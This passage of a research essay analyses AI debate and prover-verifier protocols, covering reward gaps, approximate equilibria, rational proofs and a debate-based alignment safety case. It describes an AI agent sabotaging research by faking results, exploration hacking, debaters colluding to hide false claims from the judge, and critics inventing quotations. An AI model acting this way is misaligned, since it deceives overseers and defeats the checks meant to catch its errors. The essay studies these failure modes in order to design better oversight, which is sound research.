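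The next table compares the permitted gain that limits wrong answers to 1% under each protocol, for an argument with 12 subclaims per claim, five levels and ρ = 4. Most entries come from the bound p ≤ 2ε/g. The entry for prover-estimator debate comes from Theorem 6.2 with its error parameter set to 0.002. The row for recursive debate is for the case where only one of the 248,832 final claims is false.

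| Protocol | Reward lost by a wrong answer | Permitted gain for at most 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate, opponent guesses | 1/248,832 | 0.00000002 |
| Prover-estimator debate | 1/4,096 | 0.0000005 |
| Li and colleagues, one run | 1/1,024 | 0.000005 |
| Li and colleagues, 4,700 runs | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judgements | 1 | 0.005 |

Repetition makes the protocol about a thousand times more tolerant of near-optimal play, but less tolerant of accidents. Suppose an honest prover loses one run in a thousand because either it or the judge makes a mistake. Over 4,700 runs, it would have a 99% chance of losing at least once. The designer could allow a few losses, but it takes tens of thousands of runs to distinguish a prover that loses one run in a thousand from one that loses two.

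A cleverer protocol still needs many human judgements if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case by treating the judge and an honest opponent as a single checker that sees the whole argument, may talk to the prover and can ask for human judgements on the final claims. If every step of the argument has a ρ of at least 4 and the final claims are all different, a checker that is right 99% of the time must ask for at least (1 − 2 × 0.01) × 4⁵ judgements, or 1,004. Their own protocol uses about 4,700, one per run.

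The proof starts from a true claim and any plan for asking m questions. It shows that reversing the truth values of some set of final claims would make the original claim false, and that the plan asks about a claim in this set with probability at most m/ρᵈ. The checker would therefore usually see the same evidence whether or not those values were reversed.

This also limits the reward gap. When the answer is false, a prover can argue exactly as an honest prover would if it were true. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this imitation lowers the prover's average reward by at most m/ρᵈ. To keep wrong answers to 1% at an ε of 0.001, the bound p ≤ 2ε/g requires a gap of at least 0.2. In the example, no protocol of this kind can reach that gap with fewer than 205 judgements per debate, and Li and colleagues' protocol needs 229 runs.

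A person doesn't have to make all of these judgements. The lower bound applies to the opponent's and judge's questions combined, so an opponent that reliably predicts human verdicts can search the argument itself and show the human only the flawed claim. Doubly-efficient debate works this way, so its judge has to check only one step when judgements are consistent. The bound doesn't apply to an opponent that can recognise a flawed part of the argument without checking the claims beneath it. Li and colleagues suggest that better protocols might use the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, but whether that can overcome the barrier is an open question.

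## Provers paid by a score, and debaters who share a reward

The debate protocols above are zero-sum, but some other proposals for checking a powerful AI system's answers are not. Some reward a single prover by a fixed rule, some also train the verifier, and some give several provers a shared reward. With one prover and a fixed rule, an equilibrium is any answer that gets the highest reward, so whether an approximate equilibrium gives correct answers depends on how much lower the reward for a wrong answer is.

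### Paying for a count

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) proposed a verifier that pays the prover instead of checking its answer. Under the payment rule, the true answer earns the most on average.

Their main example is a counting problem. A logical formula has n variables, each true or false, so there are 2ⁿ ways to set them, called assignments. The prover must report how many assignments make the formula true. When n is large, the verifier can't count them, but it can check whether a single assignment makes the formula true.

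1. The prover reports a number, which the verifier divides by 2ⁿ to get a share q.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and tests it.
3. If the formula is true for that assignment, the prover gets 1 − (1 − q)². Otherwise the prover gets 1 − q².

This is the Brier score, a standard way to rate probability forecasts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. (Azar and Micali's payments are twice as large.) If the true share is p, the prover's average payment is

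1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so a misreport costs exactly the square of the error, and the truth is the only best answer.

With n = 20 variables, there are 1,048,576 assignments. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether more than half of them make the formula true, and 524,289 do, one more than half. A prover who reports 524,288 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The reported share is off by 1/1,048,576, and the penalty is the square of that error, about 9 × 10⁻¹³. So a prover within a trillionth of the best payment can give the wrong answer, and each extra variable makes the smallest possible penalty four times smaller.

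For most formulas, the true share is not so close to a half. A prover who settles on one report and is within ε of the best payment must report a share within √ε of the true one. If ε is 0.0001, the reported share is off by at most one percentage point, so the majority answer can be wrong only if the true share is within one percentage point of a half.

If the verifier only needs the majority answer, a plain bet gives a stronger incentive. It pays 1 if the prover's "yes" or "no" agrees with the randomly chosen assignment, and nothing otherwise. In the example, lying then costs 2/1,048,576, about two million times more than before, though still only 0.0000019. (An exact tie would need a tiny extra payment for "no".)

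No rule that tests only a few random assignments can do much better. Two formulas that differ on a single assignment look identical unless the verifier tests that assignment, which happens with probability at most m/2²⁰ in m tests. If payments lie between 0 and 1, then for at least one of the formulas, a lie reduces the expected payment by at most m/2²⁰. Li and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their lower bound on human judgements.

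The penalties get smaller still when the verifier asks several questions in a row. The prover might lie early to earn more later, so Azar and Micali shrink the later payments. They multiply the payment by Δ/(1 + Δ) from each question to the next, where Δ is the least a prover can lose by lying on a single question. All the later payments together are then worth less than Δ, so the prover always loses more by lying early than it can gain later. But with Δ at 9 × 10⁻¹³, the smallest loss from a lie is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ on the second question and less than 10⁻³⁶ on the third. Prover-estimator debate, by contrast, raises the stakes from round to round.

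### A guaranteed loss for wrong answers

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, point out that a prover who loses very little by being wrong may "get lazy" and return a default answer without doing the work. They address this with a utility gap. A protocol has a utility gap of g if, on every question, any strategy that reports the wrong answer earns at least g less than the best strategy. A prover who is wrong with probability p then loses at least g·p, so a prover within ε of the best payment is wrong with probability at most ε/g. The limit for debate was 2ε/g, because the opponent could fall short as well.

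Earlier definitions differed in which departures from the prescribed strategy had to reduce the prover's reward. Azar and Micali at first required every departure, even a harmless one, to reduce it by a lot. Chen and colleagues report that Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald pointed out that even Azar and Micali's own protocol fails this test. Guo and colleagues instead required a noticeable loss from any strategy with a noticeable chance of producing a wrong answer. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) stays closer to the strict version, and measures the difference in reward between the best and second-best messages at the prover's first departure.

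Chen and colleagues keep all payments between −1 and 1, so that nobody can enlarge the gap just by scaling up the payments. They then work out which problems a protocol can settle for a gap of a given size. Their provers are a team with unlimited computing power who can agree on a plan in advance but can't talk to each other once the questions start.

NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. An oracle is an imaginary device that solves any problem of a given class in one step. In the table, n is the length of the question, k is a fixed number, and the computer must submit all its oracle queries at once.

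| Loss guaranteed for a wrong answer | Problems that the team can settle |
|---|---|
| A constant | Those a computer could solve in polynomial time with a fixed number of questions to a NEXP oracle |
| At least 1/nᵏ | The same, with as many questions as the computer has time to ask |
| At least 1/2^(nᵏ) | Those a computer could solve in exponential time with an NP oracle |

Each row includes the problems in the rows above it, so requiring a larger gap may exclude some problems. Even the top row contains all of NEXP, whereas a single rational prover can settle only problems in PSPACE, which complexity theorists believe is a smaller class.

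One of Chen and colleagues' protocols shows how a constant gap can arise. The first prover says whether a claim is true. If the answer is "no", the team gets 1/2 and the game ends. If the answer is "yes", the verifier cross-examines the provers with a classical proof protocol and pays 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The provers can always pass if the claim is true, but they pass at most a third of the time if it is false. Denying a true claim therefore lowers the team's expected payment by 1/2, and asserting a false one lowers it by at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With a gap of 1/6 and an ε of 0.01, the team can be wrong at most 6% of the time.

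The protocol gets its gap from the classical proof inside it, which takes a lot of work to run. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for the same problems, based on the Brier score, that takes much less work, but its gap is exponentially small. They leave open whether one protocol could take little work and still have a large gap.

The utility gap also assumes that the provers choose their plan together. Suppose a claim is true, but the first prover denies it and the second would answer any question with gibberish. The team gets 1/2. If only the first prover switched to affirming the claim, the cross-examination would fail and the payment would drop to 0. If only the second prover switched to giving correct answers, nothing would change, because the verifier doesn't question it after a denial. Neither can gain by switching alone, so these strategies form an exact Nash equilibrium with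 the wrong answer, even though the truth would pay the team twice as much. Provers that learn separately could get stuck there even when ε is 0.

### When the verifier learns too

Trained prover-verifier games have the same weakness. The original version, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), rewards the verifier for judging a claim correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to accept it. Their interests conflict only when the claim is false, so the game is not zero-sum.

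Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem. If both players choose at once, before seeing the problem, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. The outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover is also an equilibrium, since a prover has no reason to write good proofs for a verifier that doesn't read them. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information. The versions that work have the verifier commit first, before seeing the problem. Their Stackelberg equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, because a verifier that commits to checking proofs properly can count on the prover to supply good ones. These theorems are all about exact equilibria.

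Two later results cover provers that write out whole solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves that completeness and soundness hold if and only if the players are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Kim and Lee adapted that proof to their game, which has a separate solver and rewriter. Both proofs derive soundness from the sneaky prover's optimal play. If the verifier would accept some false solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by submitting it, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

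A near-optimal sneaky prover can miss that solution. Suppose one problem in a thousand has a false solution that the verifier would fully accept, and the sneaky prover never finds any of these solutions. Suppose also that fooling the verifier completely is worth 1, and that the prover plays the sneaky role half the time, as in Kim and Lee's game. Finding the missing solutions would then raise the prover's average reward by only 0.0005. The verifier has nothing to correct, because nobody has shown it a false solution that it accepts. This is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.0005, but anyone who later finds one of those solutions can fool the verifier completely.

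Kim and Lee's experiments are consistent with this. The sneaky model needed more steps to find convincing false solutions in the second round of training than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. The honest rewriter kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time on new problems. Soundness is much harder to test than this rate, because it concerns every false solution that anyone could write.

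*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) covers approximate equilibria. It first shows that Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on the assumption that an error-free verifier is possible. Without that assumption, a working protocol need not be an equilibrium. In the paper's example, the verifier accepts every true claim and some false ones. The prover switches from a message that gets a certain false claim accepted 3/8 of the time to one that succeeds 5/8 of the time.

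In Hammond and Adam-Day's own game, the verifier can question the prover over several rounds. Its loss is the rate at which it rejects the true claim it handles worst plus the rate at which it accepts the false claim it handles worst. The prover's loss is the first rate minus the second. They call a proof system valid if the two rates add up to less than 1, no matter which prover argues for the false claims. They prove that a system is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

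The proof fixes the tolerances, and they can be very large. If the best valid system has error rates that add up to 0.1, the prover may be up to 0.9 short of its best reply. The conclusion is also weak, since a verifier that accepts 51% of true claims and 50% of false ones counts as valid. With smaller tolerances, the same setup gives a stronger guarantee, because the verifier's loss is the error itself, so a small gap in loss adds only a small amount of error. If some verifier can keep its total error to 0.1 against every near-optimal prover, then a verifier within 0.05 of the best has a total error of at most 0.15 against such provers.

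This ε limits the worst-case loss, but training normally reduces the average loss. A verifier that a prover can always fool on one false claim in 10,000 may lose only 0.0001 on average, but its worst-case loss is at least 1. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimising the average is enough, and suggest adding an adversary that looks for the worst inputs. Their experiments didn't use these methods. When they trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier to detect subtle bugs in programs, accuracy was about 11% higher than with a verifier trained alone. They also ran each test problem ten times. Under most protocols, the verifier was wrong all ten times on far fewer problems than the lone verifier was, but no protocol eliminated these failures.

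Another option is to specify the verifier by hand and train only the prover, as in Self-Proving Models, a method by Amit and colleagues that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes. Soundness then holds against every prover, so a badly trained one may fail to convince the verifier of the truth but can't convince it of a falsehood more often than the specification allows. This guarantee doesn't depend on reaching an equilibrium, exact or approximate, but someone has to write down the checking procedure, which is hard for open-ended questions.

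Two recent systems rely on measurement instead of an equilibrium theorem. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) reports how often a trained verifier fails to recognise the right class from a helpful prover's evidence, and how often a hostile prover tricks it into naming a wrong one. The second figure depends on the hostile prover used, and a stronger one might succeed more often. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has language models question each other without further training and makes no formal claim of soundness. It tests whether the answers the verifier accepts are more accurate than those it rejects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, that difference collapsed and the verdicts were close to chance.

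### How a shared bonus brings cooperation back

Hammond and Adam-Day also have a version with two provers who share a loss. The provers may agree on a joint strategy beforehand, but the verifier questions them separately. The theorem treats the pair as a single player, so soundness has to hold even if they collude. A shared reward does no harm there or in Chen and colleagues' protocols because, unlike in debate, the verifier never relies on one prover to expose the other.

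The following game is an invented illustration. Two debaters meet in 100 debates. In each one, both make a false claim, and each can either challenge the other's claim or stay silent. A lone challenger takes 2 points from the other debater, while two challenges cancel out. So far the game is zero-sum. Now suppose the designer wants to save the judge's time and gives each debater a bonus of 2 if nobody challenges, 1 if one of them does and 0 if both do. The total payoffs are:

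| | Stay silent | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Challenge | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with silence as cooperation. In every exact equilibrium, both debaters challenge in every debate, so the judge hears about every false claim. But if both follow grim trigger, staying silent until someone challenges and then challenging in every later debate, mutual silence is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01 per debate, the 1/T threshold from before, and the judge hears about none of the false claims.

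The bonus gives the debaters a reason to stay silent. Without it, constant silence would still count as an ε-equilibrium at 0.02 per debate, but either debater could gain 2 points by breaking the silence in any debate, and would lose nothing later. The difference is clearer at smaller tolerances. Let e be the most that either debater could gain in total over the 100 debates by changing strategy. Without the bonus, the probability that both stay silent in any given debate is at most e. Because the game is zero-sum, at least one debater is level or ahead on average before that debate. If that debater challenged from then on, they would gain 2 points whenever the other was silent in this debate, and would lose nothing afterwards. In an ε-equilibrium of this game, a debater earns at most e in total and can gain at most another e by switching, so those 2 points can add at most 2e on average. The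 other debater is therefore silent with probability at most e.

If the tolerance e is 1/9, the two debaters can both stay silent in a given debate with probability at most 1/9. With the bonus and the same tolerance, they can both stay silent with certainty in the first 98 debates by using the randomised plan from the repeated dilemma.

Debaters can sustain silence by threatening to challenge in every later debate, but the threat works only if they can see what happened earlier and training rewards them for the whole series. If each debate starts without a record of the others and has its own reward, then each debate is a one-shot dilemma, and at an ε of 0.01 each debater can stay silent at most 1% of the time.

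The series must also be fairly long, but if the debaters are allowed to randomise, it can be shorter than the 1/T threshold suggests. With randomisation and an ε of 0.01, a series of ten debates is long enough for them to stay silent with certainty in the first six.

A designer can keep a shared bonus and avoid the problem by reversing it, so that each debater gets 0, 1 or 2 points when neither, one or both of them challenge. Each debater then scores 0 per debate under mutual silence and 2 under mutual challenge. A debater who breaks the silence in the first debate gets 3 points there and can get at least 2 in every later debate, a gain of at least 201 points. Constant silence would then be an approximate equilibrium only if ε were at least 2.01 per debate, about 200 times as much as before. The reversed bonus would also reward challenges to true claims, so the judge would have to recognise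 and penalise baseless challenges.

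## The argument from near-optimal training to honesty, premise by premise

The theorems for debate protocols assume that the players are near-optimal. To conclude that a particular AI system is honest, a developer also needs evidence that training has made it near-optimal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, combines the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

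The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends back a paper. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. Debate training is supposed to make it honest, which here means that its answers are correct. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
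2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
3. The fraction stays small in deployment, because training continues on the questions that come up there.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. The first two claims connect near-optimal play to honesty. "Global" means that no other policy would earn a debater much more. In a local equilibrium, a completely different policy might earn more, even though no small change would.

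### An average over every question

Buhl and colleagues define the equilibrium over the debaters' whole policies, not over their moves in a single debate. A policy covers every question a debater might face, so ε limits how much the debater could gain on average across those questions by switching policies. This average is ex ante, meaning it is taken before any question comes up, and it tolerates large mistakes if they are rare.

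The averaging also weakens the claim about harm. Buhl and colleagues suppose that successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions in one run of the datacentre, and that a low error rate makes that many unlikely. Say a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 50. If errors occur independently, a run contains about ten and almost never 50. But the same average allows 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors might be coordinated, so they need a limit on errors per run, which an average over all questions doesn't provide.

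### What a flat training curve shows

The claim about training has three parts: a suitable pair of models exists, training has settled into a local equilibrium, and the local equilibrium is approximately global. A theorem would have to show that the models exist. As evidence that training has settled, Buhl and colleagues would look for diminishing returns and check that the outputs seem reasonable.

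A steady win rate in self-play is poor evidence of this, because two players who improve at the same pace keep beating each other equally often. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Yet self-play on the three games raised the model's average win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 18.7% to 59.5%.

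Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the solver in their debate training with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later, 5% of the run apart. Later solvers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same solver until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling. This is much better evidence that training had settled. But the test compares the players only with their near neighbours on one training path, so it can't detect a better strategy that the run never tried.

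If one model plays both roles, as it did here, training may settle at a point that is not even a local equilibrium. Each training step combines a change that would help the solver with one that would help the critic. If the two cancel out, training stops, although either role could still improve if it had its own weights.

Curves can also be flat because the models haven't learned anything. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover's policy hardly changed. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero at every model size. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to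 the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't turn into something that gradient-based training can learn, and that small scale is only part of the reason. Their experiments are too small to establish this. In 100 iterations, the prover received only about 20 updates, and the labels at the end of each debate were noisy.

Buhl and colleagues call the step from local to global equilibrium a major gap. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some highly rewarded strategy so that training never reinforces it. Training might also get stuck in a poor local optimum without the model intending it, and they have no good evidence against that either.

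Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether training can overcome a bad start. They instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak. So a habit of lying doesn't necessarily survive when honest answers earn clearly more. However, a model can easily learn to ignore a prompt, and this solver had no incentive to avoid exploring.

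### Training a fresh opponent

A more direct way to measure how far a player is from optimal is to fix the other player's policy, train a new opponent against it, and compare the new opponent's average reward with the old one's. Any increase is reward the old opponent could have gained by changing only its own policy, so ε is at least that large. If the new opponent gains nothing, ε may still be large, because a better-trained opponent might have gained something. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on ε, while the safety case needs an upper bound.

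Liu and colleagues' results show how much the lower bound can depend on the length of the test. Besides self-play, they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The trained model won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384, so stopping at step 16 would have revealed no weakness in Gemini.

Buhl and colleagues propose a version of this test for exploration hacking. They would train one debater, Bob, further while keeping the other, Alice, fixed, and treat a stable reward for Alice as evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. But this measures how much Bob can improve. If Alice has a winning argument and never uses it, training Bob further won't reveal it, and Alice's reward can stay the same. Finding that argument requires training a new Alice against the old Bob. The new Alice should start from a different model, since a copy might hold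 back for the same reason.

In small games, a computer can find the best reply by searching every line of play. *GARIP* (2026) reports how much a perfect opponent could still gain after self-play in two such games. In Kuhn poker, where the loser of a hand gives up one or two chips, three training methods left possible gains of 0.076, 0.30 and 0.54. In the somewhat larger Leduc poker, they left 0.074, 0.23 and 0.55. The methods ran at their default settings, and tuning would probably remove much of the difference between them.

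Larger games require a learned opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general way to train one, and the opponent learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning games such as chess and Go.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied the idea to Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits in the players' hands. They trained an agent called Solly by self-play, froze it at various stages, and trained new opponents for a million steps against each frozen version. In the three-player game, the new opponents' average reward per round (the maximum is 2) fell from about 1 against an early version to about 0.25 against later ones. Self-play had made Solly harder to exploit, but opponents could still exploit the later versions.

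The two-player results are easier to compare with debate. Solly won 48 of 100 hands against elite human players, but only 44% of 1,000 hands against an opponent trained to exploit it. If two copies of Solly took turns to start, each would win half the hands, so the trained opponent gained about 6 percentage points. If a win is worth 1, ε is therefore at least about 0.06. An opponent with a larger network did no better, but a different kind of opponent might.

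By the bound p ≤ 2ε/g, an ε of 0.06 would allow up to 12% wrong answers even in a debate protocol with a reward gap of 1. Solly is a small agent in a simple bluffing game, so this is weak evidence about the ε that a large debate training run would reach. But it does show that a player can play competitively against experts and still be much further from optimal than the debate theorems allow.

Sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest is a cheaper substitute for training a language model. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. With rebuttals, each question took about 52,500 calls to Sonnet and cost about $500. Choosing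 the best of the sampled solutions raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points.

These debaters had no debate training, so they were far from an equilibrium. But the same procedure could test a trained debater. If picking the best of 20 answers raised its win rate by 5 percentage points, for instance, its current win rate would be at least 5 points below that of its best reply. This assumes that a debater could learn to recognise the winning answers without seeing the judge's scores.

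Kenton and colleagues ran something close to a fresh-opponent test. Their critic's reward levelled off early, so they trained a critic against a fixed solver with access to the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. So the early plateau didn't mean the model couldn't recognise wrong solutions. But the fixed solver was a standard Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the solver from the debate run, and the rewards also differed, so the experiment doesn't measure ε in the original game.

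### How many debates the test needs

A strong new opponent is useful only if the tester plays enough debates to detect its gain. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and the two sides are roughly even. The average result of N debates then has a standard error of 1/(2√N). A gain of g equals two standard errors when 1/√N = g, so detecting it takes about 1/g² debates.

| Reward gap g | Debates needed, about 1/g² |
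|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/1,024 | 1 million |
| 1/4,096 | 17 million |

If the tester has to measure both the old opponent's average and the new one's, each average needs about twice as many debates. Using the same questions for both opponents can reduce that number.

The last row uses the reward gap from the earlier example of five-level prover-estimator debate. Even 17 million debates would only distinguish a prover that always lies from one that never does. A prover that lies on 1% of questions loses a hundredth as much, so detecting it takes 10,000 times as many debates, or about 170 billion. The true number of debates needed is lower, because most rewards in prover-estimator debate are much smaller than a full win or loss, which makes the average less noisy.

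The estimate also falls if an honest player almost never loses. In a single run of Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest prover with a stable argument always wins, while a prover that always lies may lose only one debate in 1,024. About 3,070 debates are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the liar lose at least once. This works only if honest provers and judges make mistakes in far fewer than one debate in a thousand.

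A learner whose only feedback is wins and losses needs a comparable number of debates to determine which of two policies earns more. A tiny reward gap therefore makes near-optimal play harder to reach as well as harder to verify.

### Whether learning has to converge

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers learning methods in which the players' current strategies determine their next ones, continuously and without chance. It proves that for some games, no such method leads to an equilibrium from every starting point.

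Their main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The loop has a hole and the space of all strategies doesn't, so no continuous process can draw every starting point onto the loop, for much the same reason that you can't shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. The result extends to approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, there are games on which all of these methods fail for any ε up to about 0.09, and small changes to the payoffs don't remove the problem.

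This result doesn't rule out convergence in zero-sum debate. In a zero-sum game, any mixture of two optimal strategies is also optimal, so the equilibria can't form such a loop. Milionis and colleagues list several methods that provably converge in these games. The result could matter for games where the players' interests partly coincide, such as prover-verifier games or debates with a shared bonus. Even there, it doesn't rule out convergence for methods that use randomness or remember earlier play, and some randomized methods do converge to approximate equilibria.

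In zero-sum games, many standard learning methods lead the players' strategies to circle the equilibrium forever, and only their average over time approaches it. This resembles the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies. A guarantee for the average doesn't cover the last version of a debater, so a developer who wanted to rely on it would have to keep many versions and pick one at random for each debate.

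Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest training prover-estimator debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. Buhl and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm exists for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but that debate between language models isn't one of them. Solly's training method also has strong convergence guarantees for two-player games, yet an opponent still found a way to gain 6 percentage points.

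### From near-optimal to honest

Suppose a developer could show that ε is at most 0.001. A valid argument for honesty would then have two premises. The first is that debaters in any 0.001-equilibrium of this game answer at most 1% of questions wrongly. The second is that these debaters are in a 0.001-equilibrium. It follows that they answer at most 1% of questions wrongly.

Even if debaters are honest in every exact equilibrium, debaters that are close to equilibrium may not be mostly honest. The earlier debater with a reward gap of 0.01 is honest in every exact equilibrium, but can be wrong on every question when ε is 0.01. For any given finite game, some ε is small enough to rule this out, but this helps only if training reaches that ε.

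Buhl and colleagues state their main claim in the valid form, because it covers every approximate equilibrium, but they don't specify how approximate the equilibrium may be. Where they describe what a debate protocol must achieve, they require honesty only when both debaters play their best replies, and they hope that models converging towards equilibrium will also converge towards honesty.

The same problem appears in their supporting argument, which uses an imaginary process, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every line of debate. M would be impractical to run, so debate is meant to reach the same answers by following a single line. Since training only gets near an equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues expect the debaters' answers to match those of a slightly perturbed M. Their argument therefore requires most answers to be stable, meaning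 that slight perturbations of M don't make them false.

The argument is weakest where it goes from near-equilibrium to slight perturbation. A debater that loses only 0.01 by being wrong about everything is near-optimal when ε is 0.01, but its answers are nothing like M's, and the stability of M can't correct for that. Theorem 6.2 proves this step for prover-estimator debate with an explicit tolerance, which was about 0.0000024 in the earlier example.

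Experiments give mixed evidence on whether players become more honest as they get better at debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that self-play training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. But the experiment assigned the debaters their sides, so it doesn't show that better debaters choose to tell the truth.

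In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate. Using the best of 10 critiques instead of an ordinary one made no significant difference, although sampling noise could have hidden a small effect. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report from preliminary experiments that a fixed critic was no better than none, and conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing among 50 solutions to one question puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does, and it can't produce a trick that works on every question.

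The critic can also win with a false argument. In one of Arcadia Alignment's examples, a proposed program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. An unsuccessful critique left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning, while a successful one cut this to zero by working through a small case. The formula gave 6 steps for that case and the critique said 4. The correct answer is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict but rewarded a false claim.

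In Kenton and colleagues' protocol, the critic has a direct incentive to be dishonest, because it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. When the judge was weakened, critics also invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Such a critic may be very close to optimal play. The protocol aims to produce an honest solver, so any guarantee of honesty has to be about the solver alone.

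It is hard to tell from the solver's results which claim of the safety case has failed. Debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the model was capable of a more accurate policy. Either debate training missed a policy that would have earned more reward, or the judge and critic didn't reward the extra accuracy. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy levelled off. One could start by pairing the solver trained on correct answers with the final critic from the debate run. If that solver earned more from the judge than the debate-trained solver did, the difference would be a lower bound on ε. If it earned no more, the game might not reward the extra accuracy, or this solver might explain its answers less persuasively.
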